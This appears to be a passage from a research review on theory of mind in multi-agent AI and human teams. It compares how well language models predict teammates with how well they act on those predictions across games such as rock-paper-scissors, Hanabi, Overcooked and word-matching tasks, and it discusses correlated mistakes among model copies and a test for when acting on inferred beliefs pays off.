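Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) introduced the two terms in *Position* and argued that most tests of language models measure only the literal kind. When people can predict what someone else will do, we assume they will use the prediction when deciding what to do themselves, so psychologists can learn a lot by asking questions. A language model may reason one way when it answers a question and another when it chooses an action, so we may learn little about its choices from its answers.

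Riemer and colleagues score literal theory of mind by how often a model predicts its partner's next action. They score functional theory of mind by regret, the reward the model misses by not responding to its partner in the best possible way:

regret = Σₜ (rₜ* − rₜ)

Here rₜ is the reward the model gets in round *t*, and rₜ* is the reward it would have got from the best response.

Their simplest experiment is 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that makes the same choice every time. A win is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If the opponent always plays rock, a model that always plays paper has no regret, and one that plays at random has an average regret of 1 per round.

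| | Correct predictions | Regret per round if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Llama-2 almost always predicted its opponent's next move correctly but did little better than random play. A newer model, Llama-3 70B, still had a regret of 0.24 per round when the researchers told it the opponent's next move, so predicting the opponent was not the only obstacle. The gap between prediction and play also appeared in a game where both players want to choose the same option but prefer different ones. In that game, Mixtral predicted its partner's move correctly 97% of the time, but its regret was almost ten times that of the simple program.

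By contrast, DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it acts, predicted its opponent poorly but played almost perfectly. It was less reliable against partners that reacted to its moves, with a regret of 0.91 per round in rock, paper, scissors.

A model can do well in these games without thinking about beliefs. The simple program only tracks which actions have worked. Riemer and colleagues accept this, because they define functional theory of mind by how well an agent adapts to its partner, however it does so. So although high regret shows that a model failed to use what it could predict, a model with low regret might still be unable to handle a partner like Ana.

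### A message about a move that never happened

An earlier experiment shows how an AI team can create a second-order false belief by accident. In *Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models* (Li, Chong and colleagues, 2023), three agents, Alpha, Bravo and Charlie, searched five connected rooms for bombs and defused them. Each agent could see what was in its own room and where its teammates were, and could message the whole team. During the game, the researchers asked the agents what their teammates knew. Some questions were second-order, such as whether Charlie was aware that Alpha knew what was in a room. GPT-4 answered 64% of the second-order questions correctly, and ChatGPT answered 12%.

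In one game, Alpha told the others that it was moving to Room 8, which it couldn't reach from where it was. The researchers then asked Alpha whether Charlie was aware that Alpha knew the contents of Room 8. Alpha didn't know them, but Charlie might have believed the message and assumed that it did, or might have noticed that Alpha hadn't moved. Alpha replied that Charlie might assume it would eventually learn what was in the room, but didn't mention that it had never arrived.

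If Charlie believed the message, Charlie overestimated what Alpha knew, just as Ana overestimated what Ben knew in the case of the unread note. To prevent this, Alpha would have had to notice that its move had failed and that its message was now misleading.

Li and colleagues also had some GPT-4 teams keep written notes on the rooms and bombs. These teams finished in 12 rounds on average, compared with 28 for teams without notes. Their second-order score rose from 64% to 69% and their first-order score from 60% to 80%, so it is hard to tell whether they worked faster because they understood their teammates better or because they lost track of fewer bombs. The researchers ran only three games with each kind of team and didn't check whether agents acted on the answers they gave.

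### Household tasks with secrets

Juneja and colleagues designed EnactToM (released in May 2026) to make that comparison. It has 300 tasks in a simulated house, most of them for three agents. The agents have to open or close furniture and put objects in the right places, but each is barred from some rooms and can send only a few messages. Each also has private information, such as which cabinet an object belongs in. Nobody tells the agents whom to inform or when.

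A task counts as solved if the house ends up in the right state. Afterwards, each agent answers questions about its teammates, such as what another agent would say if asked whether a cabinet is open. Task success measures functional theory of mind, and the answers measure literal theory of mind.

An agent might also fail because an object is out of reach or a task is impossible. To rule this out, Juneja and colleagues first have AI agents try each task with all the secrets revealed to everyone, and reject the task if the agents fail. Without this step, 51% of the tasks their system generated were unsolvable even with full information.

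Seven models, including GPT-5.4, OpenAI's o3 and two Gemini models, attempted each task three times. On the harder half of the tasks, no model solved any task in all three runs, but the models averaged 45% on the belief questions about the same tasks.

The researchers read through 40 failed attempts and attributed 37 of them to poor handling of who knew what. They describe five types of failure and give counts for three:

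| Failure | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding information | 7 | An agent knows which cabinet a picture frame belongs in, but mentions it only after a teammate has guessed and the frame is in the wrong one. |
| Breaking a chain of knowledge | 8 | An agent opens the fridge but doesn't tell the teammate who needs to know that it is open. |
| Wasting messages | 4 | An agent knows which table to use. It tries to tell a teammate it can't reach, then sends the one it can reach something less important. |
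| Ignoring a partner's limits | not given | An agent twice asks a teammate to put a bowl in a kitchen that the teammate can't enter. |
| Mishandling a private goal | not given | The team needs the fridge open, but one agent has a private goal of closing it. It announces that it will close the fridge, then does so. |

The fridge example in the second row can't by itself explain why that attempt failed. The fridge was open, as the task required, and the score doesn't depend on who knew it was open.

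In most of these examples, an agent fails to consider what a teammate doesn't know or can't do, which requires only first-order theory of mind. The agent that kept quiet about the cabinet may have wrongly assumed that its teammates already knew about it, which would be a second-order false belief, or it may not have thought about them at all.

### How much of the gap is real?

Much of the gap on the hard tasks comes from how Juneja and colleagues selected them. They generated new tasks by showing an AI system examples of earlier ones. For the hard half, 90% of those examples were tasks that models had failed, compared with 80% for the standard half. The system also normally kept a new task only if a target model failed it with the secrets hidden and solved it with them revealed. This selection lowers the scores for acting, but the belief questions were not similarly selected for difficulty.

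The standard tasks went through a milder version of this selection, and the gap disappears there. These are average percentages over single attempts:

| | Acting, standard | Answering, standard | Acting, hard | Answering, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |
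| Average of all seven models | 18.7 | 19.1 | 5.2 | 45.0 |

Both Gemini models did better at acting than at answering on the standard tasks, and GPT-5.4 did equally well at both. The other three models had incomplete runs, and their missing attempts count as failures. Without those three models, the standard-task averages are 28% for acting and 27% for answering, so they don't explain why the two scores are close.

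Scores on the belief questions also more than doubled on the hard tasks, which suggests that the questions there were easier. Some may have been easy to guess, since a question about whether a teammate would say a cabinet is open has few possible answers. Juneja and colleagues don't report how often guessing would succeed. The results also seem to cover only part of the full set, because the percentages fit 40 tasks in each half rather than 150.

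There is better evidence that the agents have trouble working out who needs to know what. In one experiment, Juneja and colleagues added advice on how to coordinate to the private information, such as whom to ask about the fridge and whom to tell. The average success rate rose from 27% to 44%, so the agents could evidently carry out more of a plan than they could devise themselves. o3 also answered much better than it acted on both halves of the test. But the standard tasks don't support the general claim that models understand more about their teammates than they use.

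### The same problem as a question and as an action

In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison by posing each problem both as a task and as a set of questions. In the task version, a model gets a list of beliefs that characters should end up with and moves people and objects between rooms to produce them. Some of these are second-order false beliefs. For example, to make Ana wrong about what Ben believes, a model could let both see the part on shelf A, send Ana out, and move the part to shelf B in front of Ben. In the question version, the model reads a story that produces the same beliefs and answers questions about them.

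Four of the six models did well enough at acting for a useful comparison. These are the percentages of the 440 false-belief problems they solved:

| | Acting | Answering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80 | 77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48 | 81 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36 | 81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 | 84 |

All four models answered questions about equally well, but GPT-5 solved more than twice as many problems as Gemini 2.5 Pro in the version that required acting. Anyone choosing an AI teammate by its answers would have picked the model that was worst at acting. People who did the action version on a screen scored between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

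GPT-5 didn't solve the same problems in both versions, though. It solved 74 only when it had to act and 62 only when it had to answer a question. Slater and colleagues can't say why, but suggest that models with more training as agents may handle a problem better when it calls for action.

Acting was harder in that the model had to plan several steps and get every belief on the list right at once. But the list also made acting easier, because the model could see from it which beliefs mattered. A teammate in Ben's position has to notice what Ana believes without such a list.

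An agent's failure to act on what it can report about a teammate may be partly due to a more general weakness in acting on reported beliefs, including those that don't involve other agents. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a model alone in a maze, looking for a key and a locked door. It describes three cases in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and moved into the wall anyway. The study also estimated how much the model lost by not choosing the best action given what it seemed to believe about its position. This loss was about 43% smaller when the model reasoned before acting.

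In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) found that a model can also make things worse by acting on what it infers about its teammates, even when those inferences are usually right.

### Choosing the same word

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, July 2026) introduced the Epistemic Asymmetry Schelling Task, a test that depends more directly on what each partner knows about the other. It is named after the Schelling point, an economics term for a choice that people settle on without communicating. Two copies of a model each get a profession and the same list of four words. They win if they pick the same word, but they can't talk to each other.

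In one game, the first player is a tailor and the second is a surgeon. The words are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". The best choice depends on what the players know:

| Condition | Who knows the partner's profession | Expected word |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | both | stitches |
| Asymmetric | only the tailor | scalpel |
| Zero knowledge | neither | bicycle |

When the tailor and the surgeon know each other's professions, "stitches" stands out because it connects the two. When only the tailor knows, the surgeon can't see that connection. The tailor should expect the surgeon to pick "scalpel" and pick it too, and the surgeon can expect this because it knows that the tailor knows its profession. When neither knows, a word related to one profession is a bad choice because the partner has no reason to pick it. That leaves "bicycle", the only word unrelated to either profession.

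Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models, from very small ones to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model played ten scenarios under the three conditions and with three instructions: to give a word straight away, to think step by step, or to think about what the other player knew. This made 90 games per model and 1,260 in total.

Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on the expected word in nearly 100% of games when one or both players knew the other's profession. When only one player knew, most of the other models agreed on it in about 20 to 30% of games, which is no better than if that player had picked at random. For example, if a surgeon always picks "scalpel" because of its own profession, a tailor that knows its partner is a surgeon but picks at random will match it 25% of the time.

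When neither player knew, most models scored 10 to 30% when told to think about the other player, and almost 0% with the other two instructions. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro had trouble with those two.

### Treating private knowledge as shared

In the games where only one player knew both professions, most failures came from that player. The tailor, who knew the other player was a surgeon, often picked "fabric" or "stitches" instead of "scalpel". "Stitches" is a sensible choice only for someone who knows both professions, and the surgeon knew only its own. By picking "stitches", the tailor acted as if its private knowledge were shared.

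If the tailor concludes that the surgeon knows the tailor's profession, it has a second-order false belief, even though it was told in its instructions that the surgeon doesn't know. But the tailor may instead pick a word that suits its own profession without considering the surgeon.

To find out what went wrong, Rocca and colleagues analysed the reasoning that models wrote before choosing. When only one player knew, the most common problems were misjudging the partner's knowledge or ignoring it. When neither knew, models most often assumed that a word that stood out to them would stand out to their partner too. In many failed games, though, both players correctly described who knew what and still picked different words. These cases fit Riemer and colleagues' distinction, because the models had the right information about their partners but didn't use it to make the right choice.

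Gemini 3.1 Pro graded all of this reasoning, including its own. Rocca and colleagues gave it ten examples they had graded themselves, and its grades looked reliable to them, but they haven't measured how often its grades match people's. The explanations of what went wrong are therefore less certain than the scores, which depend only on whether the words match. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios, so the links between words and professions may match its own associations better than those of other models. Each model played with a copy of itself, so high scores may partly reflect shared habits that a different partner wouldn't have.

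### When the partner's view of the agent matters

*Don't Make the LLM Read the Graph* (Sun, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested second-order reasoning through action in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. The test used six situations, each with one best move. Five require only first-order theory of mind. In the sixth, a partner gives a hint about a card that the player should not play yet. To see that the card should wait, the player has to work out what the partner thinks the player knows.

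Gemini 2.5 Flash always made the best move in the first five situations, but only about 20% of the time in the sixth. Adding correct notes on what each player believed made no clear difference. It succeeded every time when a program limited its choice to the three best moves. Llama 3.1 70B did better, making the correct move 6 times out of 10 without the notes and 10 out of 10 with them. Correct information about beliefs was therefore enough for Llama but not for Gemini, though the samples are small and this finding comes from only one situation.

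The partner in that situation has no false beliefs, and neither do the players in the word game. Rocca and colleagues acknowledge that their test leaves out false beliefs, but a small change would add one. The researchers could tell the tailor that the surgeon doesn't know the tailor's profession, then secretly tell the surgeon both the profession and what the tailor believes. Both players would know each other's professions, as Ana and Ben both know where the part is, but the tailor would be wrong about what the surgeon knows. The tailor should pick "scalpel", so the surgeon should too, even though "stitches" fits what they both know about each other's professions. A surgeon that always picks the word for its own profession would also pass, so the same model would have to switch to "stitches" when both players know that they both know the professions.

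## When does modelling a teammate do more harm than good?

Modelling a teammate does harm when an agent would have done better by ignoring what the teammate thinks. Misjudging how deeply the teammate reasons can cause this. Even an agent that is usually right about its teammate can do worse by modelling it, if its few mistakes are serious enough or if several agents make the same mistake at once.

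### Two agents who must choose differently

Mu and colleagues use a simple game to show how misjudging a partner's depth of reasoning can ruin cooperation. Two agents each choose A or B without communicating. They get 5 points each if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same. They play 15 rounds, so each can score at most 75. Each agent can see its partner's previous choice, and every game starts from a position in which both made the same choice.

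Levels here are the orders of reasoning described earlier, so each agent above level 0 assumes that its partner is one level below it. Suppose both agents have just chosen A:

| Level | What it expects its partner to do | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | choose A again | switches to B |
| 1 | switch to B, like a level-0 agent | stays with A |
| 2 | stay with A, like a level-1 agent | switches to B |

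Two level-1 agents both stay with A because each expects the other to switch, so neither scores. The next round looks just like the last one, so they repeat their choices and never score. In effect, each thinks its partner expects it to choose A again, when the partner expects it to switch. That is a second-order false belief about an action, and both agents hold it even though they know the rules and everything that has happened.

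Two level-0 agents fail by switching together from A to B and back. Two level-2 agents fail in the same way, as does a level-0 agent paired with a level-2 agent. A pair succeeds if one agent is exactly one level above the other. The deeper agent is then right about its partner and allows for the partner's mistake about it, much as Ben can allow for Ana's mistake by fetching her from shelf A.

Mu and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B play agents of each level, with 30 games for each pairing. They also tried a version in which agents saw how often their partner had chosen each option, and three tasks that involve moving around. In two of these, agents had to get past each other on a grid. In the third, based on the video game Overcooked, they had to cook an onion soup in a small kitchen and deliver it. The table gives the range of averages, with "matched" meaning that the levels differ by exactly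 one:

| Task | Matched pairs | Mismatched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing differently, seeing the last round | 75 points | 0 points |
| Choosing differently, seeing past totals | 75 points | 0 to 22 points |
| Wider grid (limit of 30 steps) | 6 steps | 23 to 30 steps |
| Narrower grid (limit of 30 steps) | 7 to 8 steps | 30 steps |
| Overcooked (limit of 100 steps) | 44 to 51 steps | 84 to 100 steps |

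A failed attempt counts as the maximum number of steps, so an average of 100 means that no pair delivered the soup.

Agents can coordinate in the two-option game without a correct model of their partner, because even-level agents always switch and odd-level agents always stay. A level-3 agent, which Mu and colleagues didn't test, should therefore coordinate perfectly with a level-0 agent despite being quite wrong about how its partner reasons.

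### Learning how a partner reasons

An agent can try to work out its partner's level from how the partner behaves. The adaptive agent that Mu and colleagues built keeps three models of its partner, one for each level from 0 to 2. In each round, it does the following:

1. It gets a prediction from each model.
2. It picks one of these predictions, favouring models that have been right before.
3. It chooses the action that best fits the prediction.
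4. It sees what its partner does and updates each model's record.

One version, Follow the Leader, always uses the model with the fewest mistakes. Another, Hedge, picks a model at random but favours those with fewer mistakes. Each model starts with a weight of 1, and every mistake multiplies its weight by *e*⁻¹, or about 0.37. If the partner is level 1 and the other two models have each been wrong once, the agent uses the right model 58% of the time. After three mistakes each, this rises to 91%.

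Both versions averaged at least 70 points out of 75 with partners who stuck to one level. Follow the Leader lost exactly one round with level-1 partners, evidently because its first guess was wrong.

Two copies of Follow the Leader scored no points when they played each other. They see the same history, so they always make the same prediction and the same choice. At first, each predicts that the other will switch, so both stay. Each then classifies the other as a level-1 agent and predicts that it will stay, so both switch. Two copies of Hedge averaged 64 to 68 points because their random picks soon led them to make different choices.

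The adaptive agent also had an easy test, since its fixed partners all had levels it was built to consider. Mu and colleagues then tested several kinds of agent with one another in the kitchen, including some that don't use language models. The adaptive agents took 48 to 49 steps on average, and agents with a fixed level took 56 to 65. But a conventional agent trained by trial and error took 49, so modelling the partner's level had almost no advantage over ordinary training.

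Matching levels matters less when a task has more good solutions. When Mu and colleagues added a third option to the choosing game, each agent had two ways to differ from its partner. Mismatched pairs then averaged 35 to 66 points and matched pairs 47 to 74, so some mismatched pairs outscored some matched ones. The researchers had also made the models' choices more random, so it isn't clear how much of the change came from the extra option.

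Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026), in *TOM2VEC*, tried the adaptive method with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, in three Overcooked kitchens. Here a higher score is better:

| What the agent had | Average score |
|---|---|
| No model of its partner | 94.7 |
| An estimate of its partner's level | 98.9 |
| Training to predict its partner's thoughts | 106.7 |
| Its partner's actual next action and intention | 117.7 |

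Knowing the partner's next action raised the score by 23 points, but estimating its level of reasoning gained only about 4 of those points. In one of the three kitchens, agents that estimated the level did slightly worse than agents with no model of their partner. Depth of reasoning seems to be a small part of what is worth knowing about a teammate in this game.

### When shallow reasoning is enough

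Earlier simulations suggested that teammates gain little from reasoning very deeply. In *Theory of Mind*, Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014) had agents with reasoning levels from 0 to 4 play two games repeatedly. In the cooperative game, both players want to make the same choice, but each prefers a different one. In the competitive game, a seeker wins if the choices match and a hider wins if they differ. The level-0 agent learns how often the other player makes each choice. Agents at higher levels assume that the other player reasons less deeply than they do, and learn the rest from how it plays.

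Agents that reasoned more deeply won the competitive game. In the cooperative game, pairs of level-0 agents and pairs of level-1 agents failed to coordinate, while agents of different levels did well together. Level-1 agents with deeper partners did best, and reasoning beyond level 2 brought no benefit.

Pairs of level-2 agents coordinated because they misjudged each other. Each assumes that its partner reasons at a lower level, so neither can recognise the other as level 2. Over many rounds, one comes to treat its partner as level 0 and the other comes to treat its partner as level 1. The first then acts like a level-1 agent and the second like a level-2 agent, which makes them a matched pair. The level-2 agents that Mu and colleagues tested couldn't do this, because they always assumed that their partner was level 1.

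Devaine and colleagues then simulated evolution, letting the more successful levels become more common. Level-4 agents took over when every game was competitive, but the population settled into a mix of levels 1 and 2 when every game was cooperative. The model included no biological penalty for deep reasoning, so the limit came from the games themselves.

However, the two players in the cooperative game have partly conflicting interests, so some of the shallow agents' success may have come from getting the option they preferred. That wouldn't help Ana and Ben, who share the same payoff. Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of a theory of mind*, add that the results depend on agents updating their beliefs optimally, which people often fail to do.

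In Lenaerts and colleagues' own model, agents make mistakes in their reasoning. Two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a growing pot, which ends the game, or let it grow. Perfectly rational players would end the game on the first turn. Evolution in the model favoured agents that reasoned to only a limited depth and held overly optimistic beliefs about when others would take the pot. These agents typically waited until about halfway through, when there was more to share. As with the level-2 pairs, false beliefs about the other player led to a better outcome.

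Deeper reasoning made things worse in some versions of a purely cooperative game studied by de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, in *Higher-order theory of mind in Tacit Communication Game*. A sender and a receiver each have a token on a three-by-three grid. Only the sender knows where both tokens should end up, and it can tell the receiver only through the way it moves its own token. The table shows how many times pairs failed, on average, before they had succeeded with all 56 possible goals:

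| | Level-0 receiver | Level-1 receiver | Level-2 receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level-0 sender | 771 | 49 | 290 |
| Level-1 sender | 221 | 139 | 108 |
| Level-2 sender | 258 | 52 | 144 |

Two level-0 agents do worse than they would if the receiver guessed, because they learn opposite lessons from the same mistake. Suppose the sender moves right, up, left and left, and the receiver wrongly goes to square 6. The sender learns that this path makes the receiver go to square 6, while the receiver learns that it doesn't mean square 6. The next time the sender wants the receiver on square 6, it uses the same path, and the receiver goes somewhere else.

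A receiver that considers the sender's point of view avoids most of this trouble, so the best pair is a level-0 sender with a level-1 receiver, which has 49 failures. Failures rise to 139 if the sender also models the receiver, and to 290 if the sender stays at level 0 but the receiver goes one level deeper.

Second-order reasoning helped in another version, where receivers could rely on senders to prefer paths through the receiver's goal. Level-2 senders never failed with level-1 or level-2 receivers, because they could predict how a receiver who knew about this preference would read each path, and so avoid ambiguous ones. Two level-2 agents succeeded despite being mismatched under the rule from the choosing game, so that rule doesn't hold everywhere. One reason may be that these agents could fall back on shallower reasoning when it predicted their partner better.

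Modelling a partner more deeply also becomes more useful when past experience is a poor guide to what will work. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2022), in *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations*, had agents trade coloured chips that they needed to cross a board. A level-0 agent learned by trial and error which offers worked. When every game used the same board and goals, it gained 14.8 points by trading, and a level-1 agent gained 16.8. When every game used a new board, the level-0 agent gained nothing and the level-1 agent gained 22.0. Second-order and third-order reasoning brought further gains, but fourth-order reasoning did not.

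Deep reasoning usually helps more against opponents than with teammates. This may be because, as de Weerd and colleagues point out, an opponent benefits from being unpredictable, while a teammate benefits from being easy to predict. Their earlier study of four competitive games, *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2013), found that first-order and second-order reasoners clearly beat shallower opponents, but that third-order reasoning added much less.

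If Ana and Ben fetch the same parts from the same shelves every day, they can rely on routine. Modelling each other should help more when something unexpected happens, such as a part being on a different shelf.

### How accurate does an inference need to be?

Beaumaster and Schrater work out how often an inference about a teammate must be right before it is worth acting on. Suppose that acting on a correct inference gains 1 compared with ignoring it, and acting on a wrong one loses *L*. If the inference is right with probability *a*, the average gain from acting on it is

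*a* − (1 − *a*)*L*

This is positive when *a* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*), which is the break-even accuracy:

| Loss from a wrong inference (*L*) | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 9 | 90% |

In the storeroom, going to shelf A gains the team 2 if Ana is right about Ben and loses it 4 if she is wrong. *L* is therefore 2, which gives the two-thirds threshold we found earlier. If the new part were worth 18, she would have to be right more than 90% of the time.

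The inferences in Beaumaster and Schrater's experiments all concern teammates' types and conventions, such as how skilled a teammate is or what it means by a hint, rather than nested beliefs. The formula applies to any inference that an agent might act on, as Ana's choice shows, but the experimental measurements may not carry over to second-order false beliefs.

One set of simulations made a chosen share of an agent's beliefs wrong, then raised the penalty for acting on a wrong belief. In the card game Hanabi, each of four players had a hidden convention for interpreting hints. For some, a hint about colour meant "play this card" and a hint about number meant "keep these cards". For others, the meanings were reversed. A player giving a hint had to use the receiver's convention. Mistakes were more harmful when the team had fewer lives, because a team that lost them all scored zero.

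| Task | What the agent infers | Break-even accuracy, lowest cost | Break-even accuracy, highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning tasks | which rule each worker follows | 66% | 78% |
| Collecting food | how skilled each teammate is | 32% | 64% |
| Hanabi | which convention each player uses | 62% (five lives) | 85% (one life) |

The harm also depends on the kind of mistake. In the food task, an agent that underestimates its teammates sends more of them than it needs. This wastes effort, but the group always collects the food, so a higher penalty for failing doesn't affect the result. An agent that overestimates its teammates may send too few and incur the penalty. Similarly, a team may lose much more when Ana wrongly thinks that Ben has read her note than when she tells him something he already knows.

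An agent can therefore be wrong about half the time and still be useful. Beaumaster and Schrater trained simple programs to infer workers' rules in the task-assignment simulation. They were right only 42 to 53% of the time, well below the accuracy needed to break even if mistakes were random. Acting on their inferences still beat ignoring them in 33 of 35 combinations of program and cost, because fewer than 0.4% of their mistakes were high-cost.

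### When agents make the same mistake

Suppose Ana leaves Ben a note that he doesn't read. Two colleagues could warn him, but each has a 20% chance of wrongly assuming that he has read it. Ben gets no warning only if both are wrong. If their mistakes are independent, this happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, it happens 20% of the time, the same as with only one colleague.

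Shared mistakes can also help when a job needs both colleagues to be right. If each is wrong 20% of the time, the job fails 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but only 20% of the time when they are always wrong on the same occasions.

| | Independent mistakes | Fully shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Team fails only if both are wrong | 4% | 20% |
| Team fails if either is wrong | 36% | 20% |

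Each colleague is right 80% of the time in all four cases, so their accuracy alone isn't enough to predict how often the team will fail.

Shared mistakes about a teammate's conventions do harm in Hanabi when the team has at least two lives. If one player misreads a convention, another can usually still give the hint that saves an important card, but not if they all misread it. Beaumaster and Schrater measured the effect on a scale where 0 means ignoring conventions and 1 means knowing them all. With five lives and beliefs that were right 65% of the time, acting on the beliefs scored +0.09 when mistakes were independent and −0.24 when all observers shared them.

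They then asked five language models to infer the conventions from the first two rounds of 250 games, taking four separate answers from each model. The table compares the least and most accurate models, counting only teammates who had received a hint, since the models had no evidence about the others:

| | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One observer is wrong | 32% | 11% |
| All three observers are wrong | 16% | 9% |
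| All three would be wrong if mistakes were independent | 3.4% | 0.15% |
| Independent observers that three copies are worth | 1.64 | 1.11 |

The last row gives the number of independent observers who would all be wrong as often as the three copies are:

*n* = ln(chance that all three are wrong) / ln(chance that one is wrong)

Opus 5.5 makes about a third as many mistakes about teammates as GPT-5.4-mini, but three copies of it are hardly better than one. When one copy of Opus 5.5 misread a teammate, the other three all did too 78% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-5.4-mini. This may be because some teammates are so confusing that every copy misreads them, while mistakes about the rest vary from copy to copy. A better model could then make fewer of the mistakes that vary and still misread the confusing teammates.

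At its highest reasoning effort, Opus 5.5 used 13 times as many tokens per answer but was no more accurate about these teammates, and three copies were worth 1.10 observers. Using three different Claude models as observers helped a little. All three were wrong at once 7.5% of the time, compared with 9% for three copies of Opus 5.5, even though the mixed team was less accurate on average.

People share mistakes too. Beaumaster and Schrater found that, in a forecasting tournament, three of the most accurate forecasters were all wrong on 2.95% of questions, about 20 times as often as independent forecasters would be. Forecasters who could see each other's predictions were wrong together more often than those on different teams. Shared training made no difference. Talking may therefore make teammates less useful as a check on each other, although the forecasters may not have been assigned to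 teams at random.

### Testing the team instead of the model

Beaumaster and Schrater propose a test that takes both the cost of mistakes and their overlap into account. They call it the Blind-Spot Gate. It starts from how well the team does when every belief is right, then adjusts for single mistakes and for pairs:

estimated benefit = *b*₀ + Σ *q*ᵤ*c*ᵤ + Σ *q*ᵤᵥ*I*ᵤᵥ

Here *b*₀ is the benefit with no mistakes, *q*ᵤ is how often belief *u* is wrong, and *c*ᵤ is the effect of that mistake on its own. For each pair of beliefs *u* and *v*, *q*ᵤᵥ is how often both are wrong, and *I*ᵤᵥ is the extra effect when they are. Developers measure the effects by running simulations with deliberately wrong beliefs, and the frequencies by checking the model's answers without letting it play. They should let the model act on its beliefs only if the estimate is above zero.

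In the unread-note case, suppose the benefit is 1 if neither colleague makes a mistake. One mistake does no harm, because the other colleague can warn Ben, but two together reduce the benefit by 6. If the mistakes are independent, both happen with probability 0.04, and the estimated benefit is 1 − 0.04 × 6 = 0.76, so acting is worthwhile. If they are fully shared, that probability rises to 0.2 and the estimate falls to 1 − 0.2 × 6 = −0.2, so acting is no longer worthwhile.

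Beaumaster and Schrater tested the gate on 57 combinations of language models, teams and tasks. They used half of each combination's games to decide whether to approve it and the other half to check that decision, and repeated this with 20 random splits. They approved an average of 3.2 clearly harmful combinations per split when they judged by accuracy, and none when they used the gate. However, with the gate they wrongly rejected about nine combinations that would have helped, compared with seven or eight when they judged by accuracy.

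The researchers had developed the gate on these same combinations, so a harder test was a program they had not used in developing it, which inferred Hanabi conventions from how players responded to hints. Judging by accuracy led to a clearly harmful approval in 17 of 20 splits, compared with one split for the gate.

The gate needs a simulation in which developers can plant wrong beliefs, and it does not account for any extra effect of three or more mistakes at once. In Hanabi, letting the team play and measuring the result worked better when at least 80 games were available. The gate is therefore most useful when trying out the real team is expensive or risky.

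Beaumaster and Schrater recorded 73 predictions before running the tests. Of these, 48 held, 3 held in part, 21 failed and 1 went unscored. They had expected shared mistakes to help in Hanabi when the team has only one life, because a single misreading can end the game. Sharing mistakes did make this less likely, but it also left the team without a backup, and the two effects cancelled out. They also expected the gate to approve no clearly harmful use of the new program, but it approved at least one. They expected better estimates from including cases in which all three observers were wrong, but the estimates did not improve.

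As predicted, copies of a model failed together much more often than independent observers would, so the case against relying on accuracy doesn't depend on the predictions that failed. But the one-life result shows that it can be hard to tell in advance whether shared mistakes will help or hurt a particular team.

An agent can avoid much of the harm by not acting on guesses about teammates it knows little about. In a further test, Beaumaster and Schrater had the program that infers conventions withhold any hint that depended on a convention it had not yet inferred. This version did better than one that ignored conventions in all 30 settings they tried. After watching one round, it scored at least +0.30 on the scale described above, while the version that acted on every belief scored between −0.18 and −0.74.

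## Can false beliefs be detected while a team is working?

So far, false beliefs can be detected only to a limited extent while a team is working. Observers can sometimes work out what a team member believes about the task from what that person sees, does and says. There is much less evidence that observers can detect what team members wrongly believe about each other, because most studies either didn't measure this or didn't report it separately.

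The story tests described earlier ask a question. A supervisor could do the same by stopping Ana on her way to shelf A and asking whether Ben knows that she moved the part. This would take time, and the question might change her answer by making her wonder whether he saw her. *MindCraft* (2021) used players' reports of their mental states in a collaborative game, but a surgical team can't keep stopping to give such reports.

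An observer therefore has to infer beliefs from actions, which can be ambiguous. If Ana walks to shelf A, she may be wrong about where the new part is, or only about what Ben believes. Someone who saw her move the part can rule out the first explanation. So the observer has to keep track of what each person has seen as well as what they do.

### Giving teammates different information

It is easier to check an observer's inferences when researchers control what each person learns. Freeman, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Artificial Social Intelligence in an Urban Search and Rescue Task Environment*, did this with 64 teams of three in the video game Minecraft. Each team had 15 minutes to search a building and rescue victims. Players could leave numbered markers for their teammates, and each had a key explaining the numbers:

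| Marker | Key for two of the players | Key for the third player |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no victim here | regular victim here |
| 2 | regular victim here | no victim here |
| 3 | critical victim here | critical victim here |

Nobody told the players that their keys might differ. If the third player found a regular victim and left marker 1, a teammate might conclude that the room was empty and walk past.

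The players could talk, so some teams may have discovered the difference. Until then, all three players probably had second-order false beliefs. The third player would be wrong about how both teammates understood markers 1 and 2, and the teammates would be wrong about how the third player understood them. The researchers didn't test whether observers could detect these beliefs. They asked which key each player had, and that question concerns only the player's first-order beliefs about the markers.

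### Working back from a marker to a belief

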